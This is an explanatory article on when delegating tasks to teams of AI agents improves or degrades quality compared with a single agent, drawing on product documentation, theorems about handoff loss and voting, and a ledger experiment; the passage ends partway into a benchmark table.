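# Delegating work to teams of AI agents: when it raises the quality of work, when it lowers it, and what it asks of human supervisors

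## How delegated agent work differs from a single exchange with a chatbot

A large language model is a program that responds to text with more text. Most people know these models through chatbots, where they type a question and read the answer. The companies that make the models now also sell software in which a model carries out a longer job. The model searches the web, opens files, runs code and may start further copies of itself to do parts of the work, while the person waits or does something else. Whether the result is better than what one careful exchange would have produced depends a good deal on the job and on how the software divides and checks the work.

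In *single-turn chat*, a person sends one request, gets one reply, and reads it before using it. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action with a tool, such as a web search, reads the result, and chooses the next action, repeating this until it stops. An *agentic workspace* is software in which agents carry out a series of these steps and can start or direct other agents on a person's behalf.

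### One request, handled twice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run tests with a request to identify every board member of the Information Technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

In single-turn chat, the model writes a list. It can draw on what it retained from training and on its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once. Engineers count this text in *tokens*, each about a short word or part of one. Boards change every year, so some of the names will be out of date, and the model may have made up others. But the person can see the whole list, and the model has taken no other action. They can check a few names against company websites and throw the list away if it fails the check.

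The same request starts a much longer process in Research, a feature of Claude described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent reads the request, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because a long search can exceed the context window's limit of 200,000 tokens, after which the system cuts off text. The lead agent is an *orchestrator*, which means it divides the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. It typically starts three to five *subagents* at once, each handling one part of the job, which here might be a batch of companies. Each subagent can use three or more tools in parallel.

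Each subagent has its own context window and receives instructions that the lead agent wrote for it. These should include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the subagent's task. Vaguer instructions led subagents to repeat each other's searches. The subagent searches, evaluates the results, searches again to fill the gaps, and returns its findings.

A *handoff* occurs each time one agent passes work to another through a message, summary or file. Research uses two handoffs for every subagent, one to send instructions and one to return findings. If either message leaves out or distorts something the next agent needs, the work becomes less reliable. This loss of reliability is called *handoff loss*.

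The lead agent reads the findings and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, it revises its strategy or starts more subagents, and the loop runs again. Once the findings are enough, the system passes them and the report to a citation agent, which finds the passages in the documents that support the claims. The person then receives the report with citations.

In that last step, the citation agent ties claims to passages but isn't meant to judge whether the sources are trustworthy. Human testers noticed that early versions of the system consistently picked content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over more authoritative academic PDFs and personal blogs. A report based on content farms could still have looked well supported after the citation step.

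A single Claude agent, searching step by step, failed to find the board members, while the team found them. Anthropic reports a 90.2% gain for the team across its internal research test. Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page on the ideas behind delegation in its coding tool Codex, gives another reason to use separate context windows: a session can become less reliable as logs, notes and command output pile up in it. OpenAI calls this problem "context pollution", where the clutter buries useful information, and "context rot". Subagents keep the clutter in their own windows and send back only what they judge to be important, though they may judge wrongly.

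### What changes for the person

A wrong name in a chat reply is a single error, but an early error in delegated work can spread to later steps. If the lead agent in Research starts from an outdated list of the index's technology companies, the subagents search for the boards of the wrong firms, and the citation agent finds genuine passages for every name. The finished report is wrong, and none of its citations reveals the error. Anthropic warns that errors compound in such systems and that minor changes can cascade into large changes in behaviour. Because restarting a failed run from the beginning is expensive, its engineers built the system to resume from the point where the error occurred.

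Research agents mostly read, but other agents take actions that can have effects before anyone has checked the work. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes an agent that the company's own product team built for Slack, a workplace messaging program. It answers employees' questions without a person approving each answer, and it can file a ticket when it finds a new issue. Agents of this type can run on a schedule and keep working while their user is away. An unnecessary ticket is easy to close, but a colleague may have acted on a wrong answer hours before the person responsible for the agent reads it. Reading the reply is the safeguard in single-turn chat, but with these agents somebody has to set up a safeguard earlier, such as a permission, a test or a limit on what the agent can access or change.

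Delegation also changes what the person reads. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, a subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary. This is meant to keep search results and log files out of the main conversation, but it also means that the orchestrator and the person both judge the work from the worker's account of it. A fuller record exists, but when a background subagent finishes successfully, its row leaves the panel and the user has only 30 seconds to open its transcript from the task list.

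Delegated work also uses more tokens. In Anthropic's 2025 data, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chat interactions, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Some of the difference between teams and single agents may well arise because people bring harder questions to teams. *Coordination overhead* is the extra tokens, messages and time that a team uses compared with one agent on the same task.

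In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The company concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The team structure may still contribute, but comparing a team with a single agent that has a quarter of the token budget can't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the extra tokens.

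### What the products do in autumn 2026

The 2025 version of Research was fairly restrained. The lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked, and the subagents could not coordinate with each other. Newer products have dropped most of these restrictions.

Claude Code now starts subagents in the background by default, so the person can keep working. A subagent can start other subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. By default, up to 20 can run at once, and there is no limit on the total over a session. In an ordinary terminal session, only the top-level subagent's summary reaches the main conversation, so a discovery in the third layer gets there only if all three subagents in the chain report it.

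Agents can also message each other directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature with a lead session and "teammates", each with its own context window, that message one another and claim work from a shared task list. Anthropic labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default. Once a user turns it on, Claude can form a team without being asked. Claude sometimes names a subagent on its own, and a named subagent normally launches as a teammate without the user's confirmation.

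A user can have teammates write a plan before changing anything, but Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it or the user having a say. The user still has a say over individual actions, because the teammate's edits and commands go through the normal permission prompts and one agent can't give another consent on the user's behalf.

For larger jobs, Claude can write a script that coordinates the agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes runs of dozens to hundreds of agents. The built-in example, the /deep-research command, searches from several angles, cross-checks the sources, has agents vote on each claim, and removes the claims that fail. If the agents could not check a claim, for example because of a technical error, the report lists it as unverified. The user gets one report instead of a turn-by-turn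 transcript.

OpenAI's products have moved the same way. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents*, the setup guide for Codex, stated that Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked, with a default of six open threads and one layer of nesting. By September, OpenAI offered eligible users of ChatGPT Work a setting called Ultra, which lets ChatGPT delegate suitable work on its own initiative. At the other settings, the user still has to ask. OpenAI also has a beta feature for developers in which a root agent can start a tree of subagents. The agents coordinate by starting, messaging and waiting for one another, and the root agent writes the final answer. In a typical use, taken from OpenAI's sample instructions for GPT-6 Astra, the model gives each of two software releases to a separate subagent, waits for both results, and merges them into one summary.

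With Ultra, the model, rather than the person, decides whether to delegate. Claude Code has a comparable setting, "ultracode", under which Claude plans a workflow for every substantive task. A request that looks ordinary may therefore launch a team. Anthropic also has a screen, still a research preview, for people who want to hand off several independent tasks, check their status at a glance and step in only when needed. A person's *fan-out* is the number of agents they can supervise this way without leaving any waiting or unchecked. The default maximum of 20 running subagents is a software limit unrelated to fan-out. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates.

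### Which tasks need an agent at all

Plenty of requests gain nothing from any of this. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, offer a formal test for the ones that do. They call a task agentic when the best possible way of working interactively beats the best possible single-pass answer by a set margin:

$$\frac{V_{\text{loop}} - V_{\text{single}}}{V_{\text{loop}}} > \delta$$

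Here $V_{\text{single}}$ is the highest average success that any function can reach by answering the task in one pass, as in single-turn chat. $V_{\text{loop}}$ is the highest average success that any policy can reach when it can act, observe the result and act again. Both averages are taken over instances of the task and over chance. The left-hand side is therefore the share of the best interactive performance that a single pass cannot reach. If the best agent solves 80% of a set of problems and the best single reply solves 20%, the share is (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.75. If the single reply solves 76%, the share falls to 0.05, and the loop is hardly worth running. The margin $\delta$ varies with the task.

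Nobody can compute the best possible policy, so the formula is more a definition than a procedure. In practice, Kim and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models do poorly in one attempt and need several steps of interaction to do reasonably well. They add that whether a task counts as agentic depends on current models. Fixing a bug in a real software project is agentic today but may not be if a later model can do it in one pass.

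Three properties distinguish such tasks. *Sequential interdependence* means that later actions depend on earlier observations. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, can't choose the second edit until tests show what the first one did. *Partial observability* means that the agent lacks critical information and has to find it, such as the names of board members on pages it hasn't opened yet. *Adaptive strategy formation* means that the agent has to change course on new evidence. It might suspect that the network caused a crash, find that the network is working, and check the memory instead. A school arithmetic problem has none of these properties, because the question contains everything the solver needs.

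A single agent with a browser can meet all three conditions, so the test shows only whether a task calls for interaction, not whether a team would do better than one agent. It does help in judging which evidence to trust. Kim and colleagues note that teams improve steadily with size on tests that need no interaction. They cite an earlier result in which five agents reached 89% on a set of short programming exercises. In those exercises, each agent attempts the same complete problem, and a vote can cancel out individual mistakes. In a task with many dependent steps, a mistake changes what the next agent has to work with, so results from the exercises are a bad guide to how a team will do on a research project or a large codebase.

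### Who can correct whom

Kim and colleagues compare four ways of arranging a team. The table shows the lines of communication in each arrangement and its measured coordination overhead relative to a single agent.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Who can correct whom | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to an aggregator | Nobody: the aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | 58% |
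| Centralised | The orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator can correct any subagent; subagents can't correct each other | 285% |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent | Any agent can challenge any other in rounds of debate, until they reach a consensus | 263% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each subagent, plus some subagents among themselves | The orchestrator can correct subagents, and subagents in contact can correct each other | 515% |

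The independent team has little overhead because it leaves out correction. Kim and colleagues designed it that way so that any gain would come from parallel work alone. A sample script in Anthropic's workflow documentation uses a similar design. One agent lists the files in a folder, a separate agent examines each file for missing login checks, and the script collects the results. If one of those agents fails permanently, its result comes back empty and the last line of the script drops it. The returned list is then one entry short, with no note of which file went unexamined.

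Research is a centralised team. Its lead agent can reject a subagent's findings or send another subagent to look again, but no other agent can overrule the lead. If the lead starts from the wrong list of companies, no one can object until the report reaches its reader, who has seen neither the list nor the searches. Decentralised teams don't have this single point of failure, but they also have no final authority, and their agents can agree on something false. Claude Code's agent teams are closest to the hybrid form because they have a lead session and teammates can message each other directly.

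An arrow on a diagram shows only that a correction could happen. *Verification* means that a test, another agent or a person actually checks intermediate or final work before anyone uses it. With automatic plan approval in Claude Code, for example, the lead session could review a teammate's plan, but the software approves the plan without a review.

### Telling good delegation from bad

*Capability multiplication* is a rise in the amount or difficulty of acceptable work that a person can get done by delegating it to agents. The board-member request is a fair example, provided that the names are right. *Poor use* is delegation that lowers quality or wastes resources because the task, the division of work, the instructions or the checks do not fit. Early versions of Anthropic's Research feature are a clear example, since they sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers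 responded by adding rules to the prompts about how much effort to use: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than 10 subagents only for complex research. Anthropic also advises against using agent teams for sequential tasks, edits to the same file, or work with many dependencies. This is a vendor's advice about its own product, but it has some value because it runs against the vendor's interest in selling more tokens.

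The definition of capability multiplication depends mainly on the word "acceptable". A workflow that converts 500 files multiplies capability very little if the reviewer rejects most of them, or if checking the files takes as long as converting them by hand. A single number is therefore not enough to measure capability multiplication.

*Task success* is the share of tasks that a system completes correctly, and the error rate is the remainder. To compare a team with a single agent, Kim and colleagues divide the team's error rate by the agent's. If one agent fails on 40% of tasks and a team fails on 48%, the ratio is 1.2. They also use the records of each run to estimate a second kind of error amplification, which captures the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The ratio of error rates is about 1.1 to 1.3, while the estimate from the run records is about 4 to 17. A team that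 "amplifies errors 17 times" in this second sense therefore does not fail on 17 times as many tasks.

Many delegated jobs have no single correct answer to check the work against. To grade research reports, Anthropic had a language model score each one for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible tool use. This let the company grade hundreds of outputs, but it took human testers to notice that the agents were using content farms as sources.

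*Accepted output* is the work that a person or organisation keeps, such as code that a team merges into its product. *Cost* covers tokens, money and elapsed time. *Review time* is the time people spend checking the work before they rely on it. It is the easiest of the three to overlook because it isn't part of the token bill, and benchmarks seldom measure it. Kim and colleagues left out every metric that would have needed subjective human judgement, so their figures cover success, errors and overhead, but not how long a person would need to check the agents' work.

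## Mathematical arguments about when dividing the work should help

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, one wrong step ruins the result, and nobody checks the work along the way. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a correct result is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that this chance is about 90% for a job of 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete a 100-step job correctly about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step job about 37% of the time.

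This compounding of errors assumes that models fail through small random errors that accumulate, and there is some evidence that real models fail in roughly this way. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports tests on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models received an explicit algorithm for ten disks and had to list the opening moves. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if small random errors were accumulating, with no sign of a separate collapse in reasoning on long problems.

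Compounding errors can be an argument for or against teams. Extra agents might catch or outvote an error before it ruins the result, but they also add handoffs, each of which can lose information. Researchers have proved theorems supporting both sides. These theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions about what a single agent can do and how much computation the team may use.

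### Why one agent should do at least as well

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team write from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

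where $I(Y;C)$ is the mutual information between the answer and the context, meaning the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A summary of a contract can leave out the clause that settles a dispute, but it can't supply a clause that the contract lacks.

Tran and Kiela then apply this to error rates. Whenever a team's last agent answers from $M$, a single agent that has $C$ could write the same summary, answer from that summary alone by the same rule, and have the same error rate. The lowest error rate possible with $C$ is therefore no higher than the lowest possible with $M$.

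The argument assumes that the single agent can extract everything relevant from a long context, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", and that both sides get the same number of tokens for reasoning. They also relax the first assumption. If a model misses or confuses material in a long context, it is in effect working from a damaged copy of $C$, and the inequality doesn't establish whether that copy is more useful than a good summary of the original. A team can then do better than a single agent. In their experiments on questions that require linking several facts, single agents generally matched or beat teams when both had the same number of reasoning tokens.

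Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general result. They treat a team as a network of decision makers with no loops. All the agents may see some shared evidence, such as the user's request and a set of documents. Any agent may also obtain evidence of its own, for instance from a database query. The agents pass messages forward, and the last one chooses an action. Ao and colleagues compare this team with a centralised Bayes decision maker, an ideal reasoner that sees all the same evidence and always chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If $A$ is the team's action, $\ell$ the loss from a wrong or costly action, and $E$ all the evidence that enters the network from outside, then

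$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \geq V(E)$$

where $V(E)$ is the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve from $E$. The team's action can depend on the truth only through the evidence, plus some randomness, so no pattern of internal discussion can push the loss below $V(E)$.

The theorem puts an upper bound on how well a team can perform, and a team whose messages lose no information can reach it. The comparison also favours the central decision-maker, because it assumes no limit on how much that decision-maker can take in. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, subagents open web pages that the lead agent never sees. The theorem compares such a team with an ideal reader of all those pages, but a real single agent would have to fit them into its context window and use them well.

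Ao and colleagues also calculate the expected loss from relying on a message instead of the full evidence. Someone who read all the evidence might give one answer an 80% chance of being right and another 20%, while someone who read only the message might give them 60% and 40%. The expected loss is the average distance between these two sets of beliefs, and the measure of distance depends on how the final answer is scored. Under logarithmic loss, a common scoring rule, the losses from successive handoffs in a chain add up, and none can be negative. The number of agents doesn't enter the formula directly, so a long chain loses nothing if every message preserves what the final decision needs, but one bad summary can cause a large loss even in a short chain.

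They illustrate the effect with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Working alone, the model gpt-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly. Accuracy fell to 41.2% in a relay of two agents and 22.5% in a relay of five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The setup was unusually harsh, however, because only the first agent saw the question, and in the three-agent version that agent was told to analyse the question without answering it. Few people would set up a real team this way, so the figures are better evidence of how much accuracy handoffs can lose than of how much they usually lose.

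In another version, the agents passed along four probabilities, one for each option, instead of prose. On a subset of 50 questions, three agents reached 75.2% accuracy this way, against 58.1% with prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the gain to the more structured format. Part of it may simply come from agents effectively answering the question when they report probabilities.

### Why a team might do better

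Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reach a far more favourable conclusion. They describe a task by its depth, the number of reasoning steps that must follow one another, and its width, the range of capabilities that it calls for. Let $\sigma$ be the chance that one agent gets one step right. A single agent completes a task of depth $d$ with probability $\sigma^d$. In the team, $N$ agents answer every step independently, and an aggregator picks out the correct answer with probability $r$ whenever at least one of them has found it. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give the team's success rate, in the form that Tang and colleagues use in their proofs, as

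$$\left[r\left(1-(1-\sigma)^N\right)\right]^d$$

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time at each step, the team has three such agents, and the aggregator recognises a correct answer 98% of the time. The team then gets each step right about 97.9% of the time. Over 10 steps, the single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 81%, a little over twice as often. Over 50 steps, the rates are 0.5% and 35%, so the team succeeds about 67 times as often.

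This ratio grows without limit as tasks get deeper. It also grows with width, because a step that needs more capabilities is harder for one agent, but it eventually levels off. As depth increases, both success rates fall toward zero, so a team can have a very large relative advantage and still fail too often for its work to be acceptable. At 50 steps, the team in the example fails about two times in three.

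The team also gets much more computation. In the example, it makes three model calls at every step, plus the aggregator's choice, while the single agent makes one. Tang and colleagues don't count those calls against the team or let the single agent reason for three times as long. They also assume that the three agents make mistakes independently.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that repeated attempts at each step can work even in very long tasks. They again used Towers of Hanoi, which takes just over a thousand moves with ten disks and just over a million with twenty. Leading models can usually finish the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate drops to zero with more. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to new agents that saw only the information needed for that move. The agents voted, and the system accepted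 a move once it led every other option by a set number of votes. The system completed more than a million moves without an error.

In a vote of this kind, a few extra votes per step greatly reduce the error rate. If agents each make the wrong move 1% of the time, their errors are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong move (the worst case), then requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong decision in a million. A run of a million moves then has roughly a one-in-three chance of being perfect. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99% and takes around four calls per move. These numbers are illustrative and are not the settings that Meyerson and colleagues used, but the general pattern is the same.

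Voting can't repair a bad handoff, though. If each handoff loses even one part in a thousand, a million of them will almost certainly ruin the run, however good the votes are. Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because a short message can state the position of every disk, giving the next agent everything it needs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but defend it as a test bed. A more serious limitation of the run is that the puzzle is unusual. Each step has one correct answer, votes are easy to compare, and the state of the work fits in a few lines. A research report or a codebase redesign has none of these features.

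*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) considers another possible advantage, which is that agents working in parallel might finish in fewer successive steps. It proves, for idealised models, that a team can do this on some tasks. On others, the agents have to exchange a large amount of text and still need as many successive steps, so the team's only gain is that it can handle a longer input.

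### What each proof leaves out

Anchan and Sen argue that much of the disagreement comes from what each side holds constant. In the theorems against teams, a single agent works as well with a full context as with a nearly empty one, so a fresh context has no value and a handoff can only hurt. Tang and colleagues also assume that the single agent doesn't deteriorate, and their workers never hand work to one another. Their theorem is about making several attempts at each step. It doesn't cover dividing a job into parts, though some people cite it as a reason to do so.

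Anchan and Sen model the division of a job among agents whose failure rate can rise with the amount of text in their context. They measure unreliability as *log-loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the chance of success. A step with a log-loss of 0.01 fails about 1% of the time. Losses add across steps, so if they total $G$ over a whole job, the job succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$.

A single agent keeps its whole history in context, so its loss per step rises as the job continues. A team divides the job into stretches and gives each one to a fresh agent, which starts from the task statement and its predecessor's summary. This keeps the loss per step low but adds a handoff loss at every boundary. To measure the handoff loss, one can run the same stretch twice, once from the full history and once from the summary, and compare the results after allowing for the benefit of the shorter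 context.

A team does better than a single agent when its fresh contexts prevent more loss of accuracy than its handoffs cause. If a model's accuracy doesn't fall as its context fills, fresh contexts have no benefit, and the single agent is at least as good at every length. Tran and Kiela, and Ao and colleagues, reached the same conclusion. If accuracy keeps falling without limit, a team eventually does better, however large the handoff loss. If accuracy falls and then levels off, a team does better only if a fresh agent prevents more loss over its whole stretch than one handoff causes.

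In this model, a single agent could get the same benefit, with the same handoff loss, by stopping every few steps to write itself a summary and clear its context. Anchan and Sen make the same point about a job with several independent branches, where the gain comes from keeping the branches out of each other's context, whether the software calls this one agent or several.

### A ledger, worked through

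Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for the next agent is 300 tokens long. The log-loss of a step with $c$ tokens in context is

$$g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c$$

and each handoff adds a loss of 0.02, which lowers the chance of success by about 2%. They chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them. A single agent fails on about 1% of its first steps, on 5% by the 22nd transaction and on 19% by the hundredth.

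At transaction $t$, the single agent has $1{,}000 + 400t$ tokens in its context, so its loss on that step is $0.007 + 0.002t$. Over 20 transactions the total is

$$20 \times 0.007 + 0.002 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56$$

and the chance of a fully correct ledger is $e^{-0.56}$, or 57%.

Now divide the same ledger among four agents with five transactions each. The first has no summary to read, and its total loss is 0.065. Each of the other three also carries 300 tokens of summary, which raises its loss to 0.0725, and pays 0.02 for the handoff. The team's total is

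$$0.065 + 3 \times (0.0725 + 0.02) = 0.3425$$

which gives a 71% chance of success. The table shows what happens when the length of the ledger or the handoff loss changes.

| Transactions | Loss per handoff | One agent | Five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 57.1% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.002% | 16.2% |

With six transactions, the single agent's context hasn't grown enough to matter, so the team incurs the handoff loss for almost no benefit. With these numbers, the five-step team moves ahead at eight transactions. At 20 transactions, raising the handoff loss from 0.02 to 0.1 puts the single agent narrowly back in front.

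The result also depends on where the handoffs fall. If a new agent took over after every transaction, the 20-step ledger would need 19 handoffs and the team would succeed only 55.5% of the time, slightly less often than the single agent. For long jobs, Anchan and Sen derive a best length for each agent's stretch of about

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

where $h$ is the loss per handoff, $k$ is the number of tokens each step adds, and $\lambda$ is the rise in log-loss per token. For the ledger this comes to between four and five transactions. With the higher handoff loss of 0.1 it comes to ten, and two agents with ten transactions each would finish the 20-step ledger correctly 62% of the time. So the single agent's narrow win in the third row of the table is a win over a team with too many handoffs. When handoffs are costly, the better response may be to use fewer of them before giving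 up on a team altogether.

The length of a summary involves a similar tradeoff. Each extra token may preserve information that the next agent needs, but it also takes up room in that agent's context, which lowers accuracy. A summary should grow only while the information gained outweighs the accuracy lost.

### When copies of a model fail together

The voting results assume that agents make mistakes independently. Patel and colleagues, at the company Lyzr, use this assumption to show that a majority vote among five agents, each with a 5% error rate, can lower the error rate to about 0.1%. They justify the assumption by pointing to different random seeds and sampling temperatures, the settings that vary a model's output from one run to the next. They also recommend using models from different companies.

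Different random seeds don't remove an error that every copy of a model shares. Copies trained on the same data may all repeat the same false claim or misinterpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Agents can also make the same error because they received the same bad input, such as the outdated list of companies in the board-member search.

Anchan and Sen model a vote among copies whose errors are partly shared. In their simplest version, all the copies succeed or fail together some fraction $\rho$ of the time, and are independent the rest of the time. If each copy fails with probability $\varepsilon$, adding voters can bring the error rate down toward $\rho\varepsilon$ but not below it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.12, which makes that limit 0.6%. Five votes then leave an error rate of about 0.7%, compared with 0.1% if the errors were independent. Over a job of 100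 steps, with five votes on each step, the team with independent errors would succeed about 89% of the time, and the team with partly shared errors about 49%.

That is still much better than a single agent with the same error rate, which would complete 100 steps less than 1% of the time. How low the error can go depends on the pattern of shared failures as well as on $\rho$. The same average correlation can come from a few questions that nearly every copy gets wrong or from a mild tendency to fail together on many questions, and voting works much better in the second case. Without knowing that pattern, Anchan and Sen can only give an upper limit on the shared error, which is about 3% for a 5.5% failure rate and a correlation of 0.12.

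A fair comparison would also let a single agent use the whole team's budget to think for longer. Longer thinking can't remove every error either, since some questions are beyond a model however long it works on them. With a large enough budget, voting is better if the copies share fewer errors than would remain after unlimited thinking, and the single agent is better if they share more. For the smaller budgets that people use in practice, the choice depends on the error rates at that budget. Having different models vote may reduce the shared errors, provided that the models don't fail on the same questions.

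### What a check can add

Errors can compound less if a check catches mistakes before the next step uses them. For example, the agent that is right 99% of the time might have a check that catches nine in ten of its failures and allows one retry, which is as reliable as the first attempt. Its failure rate per step would then fall from 1% to about 0.11%, and its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 90%.

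Those figures assume that the checker doesn't tend to miss the same things as the agent. Anchan and Sen reduce a checker's catch rate by the probability that it shares the cause of the original failure. If it shares the cause half the time, the checker in the example catches 45% of failures instead of 90%, and the chance of completing 100 steps is about 57%. Checking also takes tokens that the agent could have used to do the step better.

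Ao and colleagues distinguish more sharply between checks that bring in new information and checks that don't. An agent that only rereads the material can't lower the best achievable loss, but running a program's tests can, because the test results are new. Their experiments with a single agent and a lookup tool fit this distinction. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 87.2% with access to Wikipedia and 90.7% without it. On questions about 200 invented entities, which the model could not have known about, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%.

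Rereading can still help in practice, because the theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every possible conclusion, while real models miss things in the material they have. A reviewer with a fresh context may notice an error that the original agent kept overlooking. Anchan and Sen suspect that such a reviewer shares fewer failures with the agent than the agent's self-check does, but they list this as a hypothesis still to be tested.

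Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analyse verification in more detail, with several rounds of messages between agents and checkers. Their theory covers agents that decline to answer, checkers that return nothing, and messages that get lost, but not agents that are confidently wrong. This is a large omission for anyone supervising real agents, because a confident wrong answer can pass through a whole team without anyone having a reason to look at it, whereas a missing answer is visible.

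A person can also do the checking, and Ao and colleagues prove that the best policy is to send a case for human review whenever the expected loss from letting the system act is greater than the expected loss from review, counting the reviewer's time, the delay and the reviewer's own mistakes. Under this rule, knowing whether the agents agree is not enough to decide whether a case needs review. The rule is hard to apply because somebody has to estimate how likely the system is to be wrong, and agents that share a blind spot may all report high confidence.

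### A test on real runs

Anchan and Sen tested their mathematical model on ledger tasks with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model. They generated 100 ledgers at each of three lengths and gave each ledger both to a single agent and to a chain of agents that handled five transactions each. Some transactions released an earlier hold or reversed an earlier payment, giving only its reference number. The agent then had to find the amount from up to 12 steps back, either in its own context or in the note left by the previous agent.

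The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000. In separate runs, Anchan and Sen measured a loss of about 0.036 per handoff to a fresh agent. From these two measurements, they calculated that the team should start to outperform the single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. They then compared their predictions with runs at depths of 20, 50 and 100.

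| Transactions | Predicted: one agent | Predicted: team | Observed: one agent | Observed: team | Correct final balance: one agent | Correct final balance: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The predicted and observed columns leave out percentage fees, because an agent given a wrong balance will get the fee wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. In both columns, a run also counts as failed if a handoff note doesn't carry the balance forward correctly. The team did better at every depth, and no prediction was off by more than 9 percentage points.

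This is decent evidence for the mechanism, since the calculation used no results from the full team. It is weaker evidence for the crossover, the point at which the advantage changes sides. Anchan and Sen never observed that point, because their shortest ledgers had 20 transactions. Their uncertainty range for it is 6 to 27 transactions, so even the 20-transaction ledgers may not be past it. The measured handoff loss is also so uncertain that it could be zero. They settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete, so the calculation was not a fully blind prediction.

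The two systems didn't use the same amount of computation either. Both had the same limit for each step, but the team's handoff notes didn't count toward it. In total, the team generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent at depth 20 and about the same number at depth 100. But at depth 100, the single agent read about 2 million tokens per ledger, because it reread its growing history at every step, while the team read about 200,000. Which system costs more depends on the length of the job and the relative price of reading and writing.

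The single agent also hit its token limit far more often. When Anchan and Sen kept only the ledgers on which neither system had hit the limit, the team still did better at each depth, though only 12 of the 100-step ledgers remained.

Other tasks may give a very different curve even with the same model. In an earlier pilot, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose around arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers barely changed, from 5.5% with almost no extra text to 6% with the most. But the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%, and in nearly all of those replies the number was correct. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to use a team. The missing answer lines are a serious problem if another program has to read the answers, but repeating the instruction next to the question might fix that more easily than a team would.

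A stronger model whose accuracy falls less as the context grows should reach the crossover later, if at all. The crossover depth of 10 is an estimate for one small model on one task. Even there, the team had an advantage but still got most of the longer ledgers wrong, including nine out of ten final balances at 100 transactions.

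## Controlled comparisons of one agent with a team

The ledger experiment covered one small model on one kind of task. Kim and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, giving the same tasks and tools to a single agent and to the four kinds of team (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid). They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, nine on four benchmarks and eight on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

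### Results by task

The table shows the average success rate across models for the single agent and for the best and worst teams on each benchmark. The figures in brackets are relative changes, so the 80.8% gain in finance is a rise of 28 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for an entry-level analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
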